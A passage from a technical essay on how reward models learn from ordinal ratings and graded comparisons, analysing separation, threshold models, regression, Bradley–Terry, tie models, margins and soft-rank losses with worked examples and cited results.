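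A deeper problem is that the model measures how easily raters tell clips apart, which may not match how much they care about the difference. Standing still is easy to distinguish from poor walking because only one of the robots moves, so the learned gap would be large even though the hidden returns differ by just 2 points. The broken robot and the idle one both get "bad" every time, so the ratings contain no information about the 42-point difference between their returns.

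### When ratings never overlap

The calculation above requires disagreement, and the six-clip example has none, because every "bad" clip scores below every "okay" clip and every "okay" clip scores below every "good" one. With the hidden returns as scores, the average loss is 0.22. Doubling all the scores and cut points lowers it to 0.06, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to about 0.00002. Further scaling brings the loss closer to zero but never to zero, so the loss has no minimum.

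Statisticians call this separation. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Sablica, Hornik and Rusch, 2026) shows that the same condition determines whether it occurs in threshold models, ranking models and many others. A finite best fit exists only if the observations overlap, which means that every parameter change that has any effect makes at least one observed answer less probable. The paper also gives a linear program that tests for overlap. Its models are linear in their parameters, whereas a reward network is linear only in those of its last layer, but the six clips show that the problem doesn't depend on linearity.

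Under separation, the ratings don't determine the ratio of the gaps either. Stretching the returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 brings the loss toward the same limit of zero as stretching returns whose lower gap is a hundred times the upper one. Which returns the model learns then depends on something other than the ratings, such as the network's starting point, when training stops, or a penalty on large weights.

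A limit on the range of scores is the simplest case to work out. Suppose the three classes contain equally many clips, the model can place each clip freely, and all scores must stay between −10 and 10. The loss then puts the "bad" clips at −10, the "good" clips at 10 and, by symmetry, the "okay" clips at 0. The spacing is even, as in RbRL, and again does not depend on the true returns. If "bad" clips are eight times as common as "okay" or "good" ones, the lower gap becomes about 2 points wider than the upper gap ($\ln 8 = 2.08$), so class frequencies also affect the spacing. These results are derived from the loss, not taken from a paper.

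Separation can affect one gap and not another. If raters sometimes confuse "okay" with "good" but never confuse "bad" with "okay", a flexible model learns a finite upper gap and keeps widening the lower one as long as training continues. The lower gap would widen even if "bad" clips were only slightly worse than "okay" ones but easy to recognise, so its size is not evidence that the "bad" clips are terrible.

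Separation is likely in reward learning for two reasons. First, each clip usually gets only one rating, so a large network can memorise the ratings even when raters are inconsistent. Second, experimenters often simulate ratings by cutting the true return at fixed boundaries, so clips with the same return always get the same rating. In both cases, the gaps in a fitted threshold model are hard to trust. Several ratings of the same clip would help if they differ, because the model can give the clip only one score.

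### Reward models for language models

*WildReward* trains a language-model reward model on a loss of the CORAL type. Its data come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and the rating of each response comes from the user's next message. In a sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% gave no feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the messages into classes. After dropping the neutral ones, the researchers had 186,000 responses in four classes, numbered 1 to 4. The reward model learns the probability that the rating is above each class, and its reward for a response $x$ is

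$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x)$$

The sum equals the expected class number. The training loss doesn't assume uniform intervals between the classes, which is why *WildReward* prefers this approach to ordinary regression. However, the reward formula does assume them. A response that certainly belongs to class 2 gets a reward of 2 and one that certainly belongs to class 3 gets 3, whatever distance the training loss would have put between them.

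If the classes are numbered from 0 to 2, the probabilities in the first table give the six clips expected classes of 0.00, 0.28, 0.81, 1.06, 1.81 and 1.97. The 42-point gap between the broken robot and the idle one becomes 0.28, while the 2-point gap between the idle robot and the one that walks poorly becomes 0.53, about twice as large. In this example, the hidden scores contained the large gap, and taking the expected class removed it.

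On the hard subset of RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model prefers correct answers over stylish ones, WildReward's 8-billion-parameter model chose the better response 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight other reward models. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, well below the best model's 95.1%. Its confidence was accurate to within 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for one of the competitors. However, the other models learned from different data, and *WildReward* doesn't compare its loss with another loss on the same ratings, so the results support the data and method together but can't show what the ordinal loss contributed.

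The experiments also don't test the gaps. The benchmarks measure only whether the reward model identifies the better response. When the researchers used the rewards to train a language model, they took the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt and trained on that pair with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons. The average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, but a reward model with different gaps would have produced the same training data if it selected the same responses.

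A threshold model assumes that rating errors are random, so it can handle occasional mistakes in either direction but not errors that consistently go one way. WildReward had errors of the second kind. Users complained when the chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, and their complaints were treated as low ratings. WildReward found and corrected 572 such cases. Without the correction, its smaller model learned that refusals are bad, and its accuracy on tests where refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

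*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also ends with an average over ordered classes, though it isn't a threshold model. It uses a language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as a distribution over nine ratings, with no shared score and no cut points. The main training data are about 130,000 preference pairs. The loss raises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response:

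$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{t<s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t)$$

This formula uses only the order of the digits. Replacing 9 with 900 would not change the loss, but it would greatly change the reward, which is the average rating. As in WildReward, the even spacing comes from the step that turns probabilities into a reward. Taking the most probable rating instead of the average produced many ties and reduced benchmark scores by 8.7 to 17.5 points.

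A second stage of training adds the labels "bad", "normal" and "good", which shift probability towards ratings 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. On general data, where another AI model supplied most of the labels, they barely affected accuracy: the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks without them and 73.9% with them. On role-play dialogues labelled by six human experts, they raised a smaller model's overall score from 68.1% to 70.2% when the training data also included general preferences. They had a clearer effect on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The average mismatch on RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

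The researchers also tried uneven regions, with 0–3 for "bad", 4–5 for "normal" and 6–9 for "good". The average accuracy was 73.8%, almost the same as with even regions, and they conclude that the method is robust to the choice of boundaries. This holds for ranking responses, but an agent that maximises expected reward might still behave differently under the two scales, because its choices depend on the distances between rewards as well as their order.

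### Regression treats class numbers as amounts

The simplest loss for ratings is the squared difference between a clip's predicted return and its class number $c$:

$$L = \bigl(\hat G(\tau) - c\bigr)^2$$

This loss treats the class numbers as equally spaced, which Stevens warned against. It is zero when the predicted return is 0 for every "bad" clip, 1 for every "okay" clip and 2 for every "good" clip, which puts neighbouring classes exactly one point apart and removes differences within each class. Predicting the six clips' hidden returns exactly would give an average squared error of 288. Much of that comes from the scale of the returns, but even after the best shift and rescaling, the error is 0.37, more than half the 0.67 from predicting 1 for every clip.

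When similar clips receive different ratings, squared error is smallest if the prediction equals their average class number, which is the same quantity as WildReward's expected class. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, regression on class numbers would therefore give the same rewards as a threshold model that outputs the expected class, provided the threshold model's assumptions held. With limited data the two can differ, because squared error penalizes large errors more heavily and the threshold model relies on its assumptions about the rater. But choosing between these two methods affects the gaps less than choosing between a threshold model's hidden score and its expected class.

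Unlike RbRL and threshold models, regression fixes the overall level of the rewards. In a threshold model, the returns and the cut points can all rise by the same amount without changing any probability. In regression with classes numbered 0, 1 and 2, a 50-step "good" clip must have an average reward of 0.04 per step, and a "bad" clip an average of 0. Renumbering the classes −1, 0 and 1 would give the "bad" clip −0.02 per step. In a task where the agent can end an episode early, the second numbering would make stopping better than continuing badly, while the first would make the agent indifferent between the two. The raters did not judge whether stopping was better, so this difference comes entirely from where the numbering starts.

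In work on language models, ratings now often appear alongside comparisons. The 2024 HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, soon had a companion subtitled *Complementing Ratings with Preferences*, and HelpSteer3-Preference followed in 2025.

### A logarithmic target joined to the RbRL loss

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* regresses on a transformed class number instead of the number itself. The target return for a clip with rating $y$ is

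$$R(\tau) = \ln\Bigl(1 + \alpha \sum_t y\Bigr)$$

where the sum adds the rating once for each step of the clip and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the experiments. The paper chose the logarithm to compress large values and keep training stable early on, when most clips have low ratings. It describes the result as a mapping to smooth continuous values, but a scale with four classes still has only four targets.

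The formula also sets the spacing between classes, as this calculation (not from the paper) shows. If the sum has 50 equal terms, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give targets of 0, $\ln 26 = 3.26$, $\ln 51 = 3.93$ and $\ln 76 = 4.33$. The gaps are 3.26, 0.67 and 0.40, so the lowest is almost five times the next. With a single term, the gaps are 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22, and the lowest is only 1.4 times the next. Clip length, which an engineer might choose for convenience, therefore changes how far below "okay" the reward model is trained to score "bad".

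For the walking robot, the 50-term formula happens to work well. It gives a ratio of 4.8 between the gaps, and the true gaps between the class averages are 23.5 and 4.5, a ratio of 5.2. But the formula would give the same ratio in a task where "bad" and "okay" were nearly equal and only "good" clips achieved anything.

The paper doesn't use this regression alone. It adds the RbRL loss, and two learned weights balance the parts:

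$$L = \frac{L_{\text{RbRL}}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \ln\lambda_1 + \frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \ln\lambda_2$$

A small $\lambda$ gives its loss more weight, and the logarithms keep both $\lambda$s from growing without limit. For a fixed value of either loss, the best $\lambda^2$ equals that loss, so each part gets a weight inversely proportional to its current loss. If the RbRL loss is 0.5 and the regression loss is 2, their weights settle at 1 and 0.25. The weights therefore reflect how closely the reward model fits each target. The paper goes further, interpreting them as the model's confidence in each part and comparing them to the way people shift between sorting things into categories and judging them on a continuous scale, but the weights don't measure how people rate.

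The two parts also put "okay" in different places. With three classes on a scale from 0 to 1, the RbRL loss pulls it to 0.5, while the regression target with 50 terms is 0.83. The final spacing is a compromise that changes whenever the learned weights change.

The experiments covered six simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a four-legged robot. For each task, the researchers set boundaries on the true reward by hand and used them to generate 2,000 ratings early in training. They tried scales of two to six classes and ran each setup ten times for 4 million steps. The combined method consistently earned higher returns than RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, it also did better than an agent trained on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

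The comparison with PPO needs some caution. Picking the best of five settings for the number of classes after seeing the results favours the learned reward. A learned reward can also make a task easier to learn within 4 million steps without ranking policies more accurately than the true reward does.

The researchers also tested three reduced versions of the method: one with equal fixed weights, one with only the RbRL part, and one with only the regression part. The full method usually did best, though equal weights or regression alone did slightly better on the pole-balancing and walking tasks with two and four classes. The single-part versions sometimes did well but were less reliable across tasks and numbers of classes, which is reasonable evidence that combining the losses helped.

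It is less clear why it helped. None of these versions replaces the logarithmic target with plain class numbers, so we can't tell from the experiments how much of the benefit came from adding a regression and how much from the large lowest gap. With two classes there is only one gap, so any benefit there must have another cause. The regression may help by fixing the level and scale of the rewards, which RbRL leaves open. The simulated ratings came from fixed boundaries, so they contained none of the confusions between classes that a threshold model could have used to learn the gaps.

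## What is kept when ratings become pairs or ordered lists?

Comparisons don't need the bins, cut points or target numbers that RbRL, threshold models and regression use to place the classes on a scale. If a rater calls one clip "good" and another "okay", the reward model only has to give the first a higher predicted return.

### From six ratings to twelve comparisons

The ratings put 12 of the 15 pairs of clips in order, four for each combination of two classes. The other three pairs are ties, which losses for strict preferences leave out. *PiRank* (Swezey, Grover and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of RankNet, a widely used loss for ranking search results, which sums only over pairs with different labels.

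Ties can be far more common than this. If a rater calls 80 of 100 clips "bad" and puts ten in each of the other classes, only 1,700 of the 4,950 pairs have a winner. Those pairs come from just 100 ratings, so one wrong rating can produce many wrong pairs. If one of the ten clips rated "good" was really bad, it wrongly beats 80 "bad" clips and ten "okay" ones.

The comparisons also lose the absolute judgment in a rating, since rating the same clips "okay", "good" and "excellent" instead would have produced the same 12 winners. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when they asked annotators to compare pairs of chatbot responses. They let annotators answer "Neither response is valid" when both responses were too poor for a meaningful winner, but had to exclude those answers from training.

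Their annotators also rated every response on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, Wang's group converted ratings into pairs and found the resulting reward models "comparatively lackluster", but gave no figures.

### The logistic loss keeps widening the gaps

The usual loss for pairs comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one clip beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their returns. If $d$ is the winner's predicted return minus the loser's, the loss is

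$$L = -\ln \sigma(d)$$

Each training step raises the winner's return and lowers the loser's with equal strength, $\sigma(-d)$, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome. If the model's returns equal the hidden returns, this strength is 0.12 for the idle robot (2) against the one that walks poorly (4), and 0.002 for the idle robot against the one that walks well (8). Both pairs have the same label, although the robots are one class apart in the first pair and two in the second.

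The next table gives average losses for several possible reward models. Its last two columns show the hinge loss and a loss for ties, both explained below. These figures and the later calculations on the six clips follow from the formulas and don't come from a paper.

| Predicted returns (worst clip to best) | Logistic loss, 12 pairs | Hinge loss, 12 pairs | Tie loss, 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 (the hidden returns) | 0.02 | 0 | 14.4 |
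| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 0.00003 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0, 0, 50, 76, 74, 100 (one pair wrong) | 0.18 | 0.25 | 16.9 |

The hidden returns do well on the logistic loss, whereas on the RbRL loss they did worse than every other model in the comparison. But when the data are perfectly ordered, the logistic loss has the same separation problem as threshold models. Stretching the returns always lowers the loss, so the gaps between classes grow until a penalty on large weights or early stopping limits them. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's chat models, reports training the reward model for only one pass over the data because longer training could lead to overfitting.

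The stopping rule then helps determine the spacing. When returns are limited to between −10 and 10, the spacing is the same as in a threshold model, because clips from the other classes act as the cut points.

Even with ties left out, the loss can shrink differences within a class. All "okay" clips are compared with the same "bad" and "good" clips. The comparisons with "bad" clips raise their predicted returns and those with "good" clips lower them, so the loss favours the same return for every "okay" clip. This effect fades at the bottom of the scale. The broken robot is already so far below the "okay" clips that training barely changes its predicted return, so most of the 42-point difference from the idle robot can survive if the model has somehow learned it.

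A low enough logistic loss also guarantees that the order is right. Each pair in the wrong order adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss, so if the total over the 12 pairs is below 0.69, every pair is in the right order. A higher total does not always mean that a pair is wrong, since the third row of the table has every pair right but a higher loss than the last row, which has one pair wrong. RbRL's loss gives no such guarantee about the order, even when it is low.

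### The hinge loss stops at its margin

The hinge loss sets a margin $M$ and penalises a pair only while the gap falls short of it:

$$L = \max(0,\ M - d)$$

Training pushes the two clips apart with constant strength until the gap reaches $M$, then stops. With $M = 1$, all four correctly ordered models in the table have a loss of zero. The hinge loss therefore guarantees the order of the classes but does not determine the spacing between them or the differences within them, as long as clips from different classes stay at least $M$ apart.

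Something other than the loss then has to determine which of the zero-loss models is learned. For instance, a penalty on the squared returns selects the smallest returns that satisfy all the margins. For three equally large classes, these are −1, 0 and 1, which are again evenly spaced, this time because of the penalty.

An engineer can instead make the margin proportional to the distance between the classes, with 1 for neighbouring classes and 2 for a pair rated "bad" and "good". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with a logistic loss, where the margin is 3 when a response scored 5 is preferred to one scored 2. Such margins treat every step on the scale as equally large, as regression on class numbers does.

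With the hinge loss, the larger margin often changes nothing. If every "okay" clip scores at least 1 above every "bad" clip, and every "good" clip at least 1 above every "okay" clip, then every "good" clip already scores at least 2 above every "bad" one. The larger margin matters when the comparisons with "okay" clips are missing. This can easily happen with language models, because the two responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, and a prompt may have a "bad" and a "good" response but no "okay" one.

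### Ordered lists

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which someone picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. For a list with one clip from each class, the loss is

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+e^{o}+e^{b}} - \ln\frac{e^{o}}{e^{o}+e^{b}}$$

where $g$, $o$ and $b$ are the predicted returns of the "good", "okay" and "bad" clips. At each choice, training raises the return of the clip that should win, with a strength of one minus its current probability. It lowers the return of each remaining clip in proportion to that clip's probability.

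Take the clips with hidden returns of 10, 5 and 2. The probability of choosing the right clip is 0.993 at the first step and 0.953 at the second, for a total loss of 0.056. The three pairwise logistic losses also add up to 0.056. For lists in clearly the right order, the two losses are nearly identical, and Plackett–Luce also widens gaps without limit. It needs a strict order, too, so the six clips have to be split into lists of three with one clip from each class. (Soft ranks use similar lists but penalise errors in position.)

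Swezey's group object that a pairwise loss treats a mistake at the top of a list the same as one at the bottom. LambdaRank, a method for search engines, addresses this by weighting each pair by how much swapping the two items would change NDCG, a common score for search results. But NDCG first converts a label $y$ into $2^y - 1$, so the labels 0 ("bad"), 1 ("okay") and 2 ("good") become 0, 1 and 3. The weights therefore reintroduce an assumption about class spacing, that the gap between "okay" and "good" is twice the gap between "bad" and "okay".

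### Should two "bad" clips count as a tie?

The three pairs with equal ratings can stay in the data if the model includes ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use a model by Rao and Kupper, in which a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\alpha) - \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

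Chen's group set $\alpha = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so two equally good items tie half the time. A win still pushes the two returns apart, while a tie pulls them together more strongly as the gap between them grows, up to a fixed maximum.

The last column of the table uses this setting. With the hidden returns as rewards, the loss is 0.88 for the two "okay" clips, 1.40 for the two "good" ones and 41 for the two "bad" ones. Modelling the ties therefore strongly pushes the model towards giving a broken robot and an idle one the same reward. The gaps between classes can still grow without limit.

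This pull helps when a tie means that two items are about equally good. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often gave tied pairs sizeable differences in reward, while a tie model kept these differences near zero and preserved large ones for clear wins. In experiments by Chen's group, the ties were pairs of translations or summaries of nearly equal estimated quality. Performance fell when the researchers added these pairs to ordinary direct preference optimization as if they had winners, but not when they used the tie models.

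Two equal ratings are weaker evidence of equality than a tie in a direct comparison. Someone who rates two robots "bad" hasn't compared them, and Wang's annotators preferred one response in nearly half of the pairs with equal ratings. I would therefore leave out ties that come only from ratings, unless the rating classes are so narrow that differences within them don't matter.

Forcing annotators to choose between two items creates a different error. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, show that when people who would often declare a tie must pick a winner at random instead, Bradley–Terry training underestimates the differences in reward. With $\alpha = \ln 3$, a true difference of 2 shrinks to 1.61, and small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones. Under the same model, dropping the ties raises the estimate to 2.80, because the remaining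 answers favor the better item too strongly. Under Davidson's alternative model of ties, dropping them leaves the difference at exactly 2. Once the ties are dropped, we can't tell from the remaining comparisons which model is right.

### Adding margins to graded comparisons

With graded comparisons, the loss can also take the strength of each preference into account. *Llama 2* used four grades and subtracted a margin from the gap in the logistic loss:

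$$L = -\ln\sigma(d - m)$$

One version set the margin $m$ to 3, 2, 1 or 0, for ratings from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". The loss keeps falling as the score difference $d$ grows past $m$, whereas a hinge loss reaches zero at its margin. For a pair that is already clearly in the right order, subtracting $m$ from $d$ multiplies the loss by about $e^m$, so a margin of 3 gives the pair about 20 times its usual weight.

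*Llama 2* reports that margins made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clearly different responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) dropped the margin because the improvement diminished with more data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that margins alone helped only slightly on pairs with strong preferences, where the differences were already large, but were effective when added to all the data.

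Wang's group proposed multiplying the loss by the grade instead. A "much better" pair then counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one, with no required difference in reward. Their 70-billion-parameter reward models allow a comparison on the same preferences:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, grades ignored | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by the grade | 92.7 |
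| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression on ratings, then Bradley–Terry multiplied by the grade | 93.7 |

Regression on single ratings did slightly better than any loss on comparisons alone, and training on both kinds of data did best. The differences are small, but they give no reason to discard ratings once comparisons are available. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the multiplied loss for its reward models.

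### Grades as probabilities

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each grade into a number $z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The loss becomes

$$L = -z\ln\sigma(d) - (1-z)\ln\sigma(-d)$$

Training now stops when $\sigma(d) = z$, so each grade $z$ has a finite target gap of $\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$. An engineer could use the same loss for rated clips, with a grade of 0.75 for neighbouring classes and 0.9 for "bad" against "good". The target gaps would be 1.10 and 2.20. The second is exactly twice the first, so the classes would be evenly spaced, but other grades could space them differently.

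The paper's main theoretical result, on how much data is needed, assumes that the average grade for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Binary labels are then finer labels with extra random noise, and both lead to the same reward model given unlimited data. The paper proves that, with limited data, finer labels never increase Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that a model will do as well on new data as on its training data. Any graded scale that satisfies the assumption therefore has a complexity between that of binary labels and that of the exact population shares.

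The experiments agree with the theorem, but a large reward model generated all the labels in a way that made the assumption true. A small Llama model trained on binary labels chose the better response in 76.7% of RewardBench comparisons, compared with 80.2% for three grades, 81.0% for five and 81.9% for the exact probabilities. In a separate test with a fixed number of pairs, replacing a quarter to three quarters of them with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.7 points. When every pair was a tie, the rewards collapsed towards a constant and accuracy fell below 50%. The same would happen early in training if all the clips were rated "bad" and the loss treated them as ties.

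Annotators may not use grades in the way the theorem requires. If everyone agrees that one answer is slightly better, the share of the population that prefers it is 1, but the grade is recorded as 0.75. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. That would make the numbers consistent, but annotators would be reporting expected agreement instead of the size of the difference.

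### Learning the thresholds between grades

*Beyond Binary Preferences* applies a threshold model to the difference between two responses' rewards. It uses seven grades, from −3 ("significantly worse") to 3 ("significantly better"), with 0 for responses that are about equal. The six thresholds between grades are learned during training. With only three grades and symmetric thresholds, the model is identical to Rao and Kupper's model of ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues had argued that extending that model to five grades would require several hard-to-tune settings. Learning the thresholds largely avoids this problem, though the penalty described below still needs a setting.

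The main difference between the threshold model and a loss with an added margin is that only the threshold model penalizes reward differences that are too large for the grade. Suppose "slightly better" covers differences between 0.5 and 2. Under the threshold model, the loss for a pair with that grade rises from 1.03 at a difference of 1.25 to 4.27 at a difference of 6. With a logistic loss and a margin of 1, the loss for the same pair falls from 0.58 to 0.01.

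Separation affects this model too, so *Beyond Binary Preferences* adds a penalty on the squared thresholds. Without it, both thresholds and rewards kept growing in the experiments. The scale of the rewards therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

The researchers trained three language models on each of two datasets and compared the symmetric threshold model with margins, multiplied losses and probability labels. The threshold model had the best average score in three of the six settings on RewardBench and in four on RM-Bench. Averaged over all six, it scored 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for multiplied losses, and 63.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 62.8% for margins. All runs used a single random seed, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

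The improvement in predicting grades was clearer. On held-out comparisons, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The best results from the other reward models, with thresholds fitted after training, were 16.1% and 48.7%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that its threshold model made 282 mistakes on RewardBench, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The average amount by which the wrong response outscored the right one fell from 3.83 to 0.50. This second drop is hard to interpret, because the penalty keeps the threshold model's rewards small while ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards can grow freely. Dividing all rewards by ten would make the average ten times smaller without correcting any mistakes.

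One test suggests that the RewardBench average depends little on the strength of the preferences in the training data. The researchers randomly moved every training grade one step up or down, which often changed the strength of a preference but never reversed it. The average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original grades. Replacing half the grades with random ones, which reversed many preferences, lowered it to 75.7%.

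## How does regression on soft ranks work, and what is guaranteed?

R4, the method of Kharyal and colleagues, trains the reward model so that each clip's position in a list sorted by predicted return matches its class number. Pairwise losses instead compare the predicted returns of two clips. Suppose a list contains one "bad", one "okay" and one "good" clip, with class numbers 0, 1 and 2. If the reward model has learned the right order, sorting by predicted return puts the clips in positions 0, 1 and 2. Like regression on class numbers, R4 minimises a squared error, but the error is in the rank rather than the return.

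### True ranks have no useful gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each predicted return, the training algorithm computes the derivative of the loss, which shows whether a slightly higher prediction would raise or lower the loss. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

The predicted returns 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ranks 1, 0 and 2, counting from 0 for the lowest. Raising the 3.2 to any value below 4.5 leaves all three ranks unchanged. Once it passes 4.5, two ranks change by a whole position. The derivative of the ranks is therefore zero everywhere except at ties, where it doesn't exist. Blondel, Teboul and colleagues note in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020) that this rules out using true ranks inside a network trained by gradient descent. A loss based on true ranks can measure errors in the order, but it provides no useful gradient for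 correcting them.

Soft ranks change smoothly with the returns instead of jumping. A clip's true rank is the number of clips below it, so one simple method replaces each yes-or-no comparison in that count with a smooth function of the difference between the two returns. R4 instead uses a geometric method from Blondel and colleagues.

### The nearest point on the permutahedron

Three items have six rankings, such as (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). Plotted as points in space, these rankings lie in the plane where the coordinates add up to 3 and form the corners of a regular hexagon. For $n$ items, the same construction gives a solid called the permutahedron, with one corner for every ranking. Its other points are averages of rankings.

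To compute soft ranks, divide the values by the smoothing strength ε and find the nearest point of the permutahedron $\mathcal{P}$:

$$\hat R = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left\lVert y - \hat G/\varepsilon \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat G$ is the list of predicted returns and $\hat R$ is the list of soft ranks. A small ε spreads the values out, so the nearest point is usually a corner, where the soft ranks equal the true ranks. A large ε brings the values closer together, so the nearest point is near the centre of the hexagon, where all three soft ranks are close to 1.

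Finding this point doesn't require a search. Blondel and colleagues reduce the problem to isotonic regression, which finds the closest sequence that never decreases. For the values above and ε = 2, the steps are:

1. Sort the values and divide them by 2, which gives 0.5, 1.6 and 2.25.
2. Subtract the true ranks 0, 1 and 2, leaving 0.5, 0.6 and 0.25.
3. Wherever this sequence decreases, replace the offending neighbours with their average. The last two become 0.425 each. That is below the first number, 0.5, so all three become 0.45.
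4. Subtract the result from the scaled values, which gives soft ranks of 0.05, 1.15 and 1.8.

In the original order, the soft ranks are (1.15, 0.05, 1.8). With ε = 1, the differences in the second step are 1.0, 2.2 and 2.5. These are already in increasing order, so subtracting them gives the true ranks exactly.

| ε | Soft ranks of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.07, 0, 1.93 |
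| 2 | 1.15, 0.05, 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.03, 0.81, 1.16 |

Each row adds up to 3, as every point of the hexagon must. (Kharyal and colleagues illustrate soft ranks with the same three values, but the numbers they print don't pass this check.)

Values that the third step averages together form a pool. Blondel and colleagues prove that if every gap between neighbouring values is at least ε, no pools form and the soft ranks are exact. They also prove that if every gap is smaller than ε, all the values form one pool. When only some gaps are smaller than ε, the pools depend on the averages. At ε = 2, for example, the gap between 1.0 and 3.2 is larger than ε, but all three values still form one pool because the gap above 3.2 is small.

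The derivatives also depend on the pools. In a pool of $m$ values, the derivative of each soft rank is $(1-1/m)/\varepsilon$ with respect to its own value and $-1/(m\varepsilon)$ with respect to each of the other values. When a value is alone in its pool, $m=1$ and the derivative is zero, so a clip has a gradient only while it shares a pool with another clip.

This derivative never has the wrong sign, since raising a value can't lower its soft rank. By contrast, *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (Petersen, 2022) shows that smoothing a sorting procedure with the logistic function can produce gradients with the wrong sign.

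### R4's training loss

At each update, R4 draws one clip at random from every rating class, adds up the predicted rewards along each clip and computes the soft ranks of the resulting returns. The loss for the draw is the ranking mean squared error, or rMSE:

$$\text{rMSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl(\hat R(\tau_i) - c(\tau_i)\bigr)^2$$

where $c(\tau_i)$ is the clip's class number. Because each class supplies exactly one clip, no draw contains two clips with the same rating, and the method needs no rule for ties.

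A single draw uses very little of the data, and Kharyal and colleagues warn that it can give a biased gradient and hinder learning. They therefore average the loss over 64 draws per update, with ε = 1. The six walking-robot clips allow only eight different draws, since each draw takes one of two clips from each of three classes, so each would come up about eight times per update.

Blondel and colleagues had already trained models with a squared error on soft ranks, aiming to maximise Spearman's rank correlation, a score from −1 to 1 for how well two rankings agree. On 21 datasets, they trained linear models to predict complete rankings and compared this method with ordinary regression on the same rank numbers. Soft ranks did better on 15 datasets, about equally well on four and worse on two. On a housing dataset, the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.77 with soft ranks. This is good evidence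 that soft ranks can help, but each training example came with a full ranking, whereas R4 has to assemble its rankings from separate ratings.

### Close returns: R4 becomes regression on class numbers

The behaviour of rMSE depends on the size of the gaps between returns relative to ε. The following analysis combines the soft-rank formulas with the loss and doesn't come from a paper.

Suppose first that all the returns in a draw are in one pool, as they will be if they are close together. The projection then only shifts the scaled returns so that they have the right average, and the loss becomes

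$$\text{rMSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\frac{\hat G_i - \bar G}{\varepsilon} - (c_i - \bar c)\right)^2$$

where $\bar G$ is the average predicted return in the draw and $\bar c$ the average class number. This is least-squares regression on class numbers, except that the overall level of the returns no longer matters and ε sets the scale.

For example, suppose the reward model predicts 0 for an "okay" clip, 0.5 for a "bad" one and 1 for a "good" one. With ε = 1, the soft ranks are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, while the class numbers are 1, 0 and 2. The derivative for each clip is 2/3 of its error, so training correctly raises the predictions for the "okay" and "good" clips with a strength of 0.33 and lowers the prediction for the "bad" one with a strength of 0.67.

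If each return could move freely, small gradient steps would take the three returns in a straight line to the point where neighbouring classes lie exactly ε apart. This line stays inside the hexagon, so the formula holds along its whole length. Training that starts from similar returns therefore tends to space the classes evenly, whatever the true spacing.

It also shrinks within-class differences. While every draw forms one pool, these differences add

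$$\frac{n-1}{n^2\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} v_i$$

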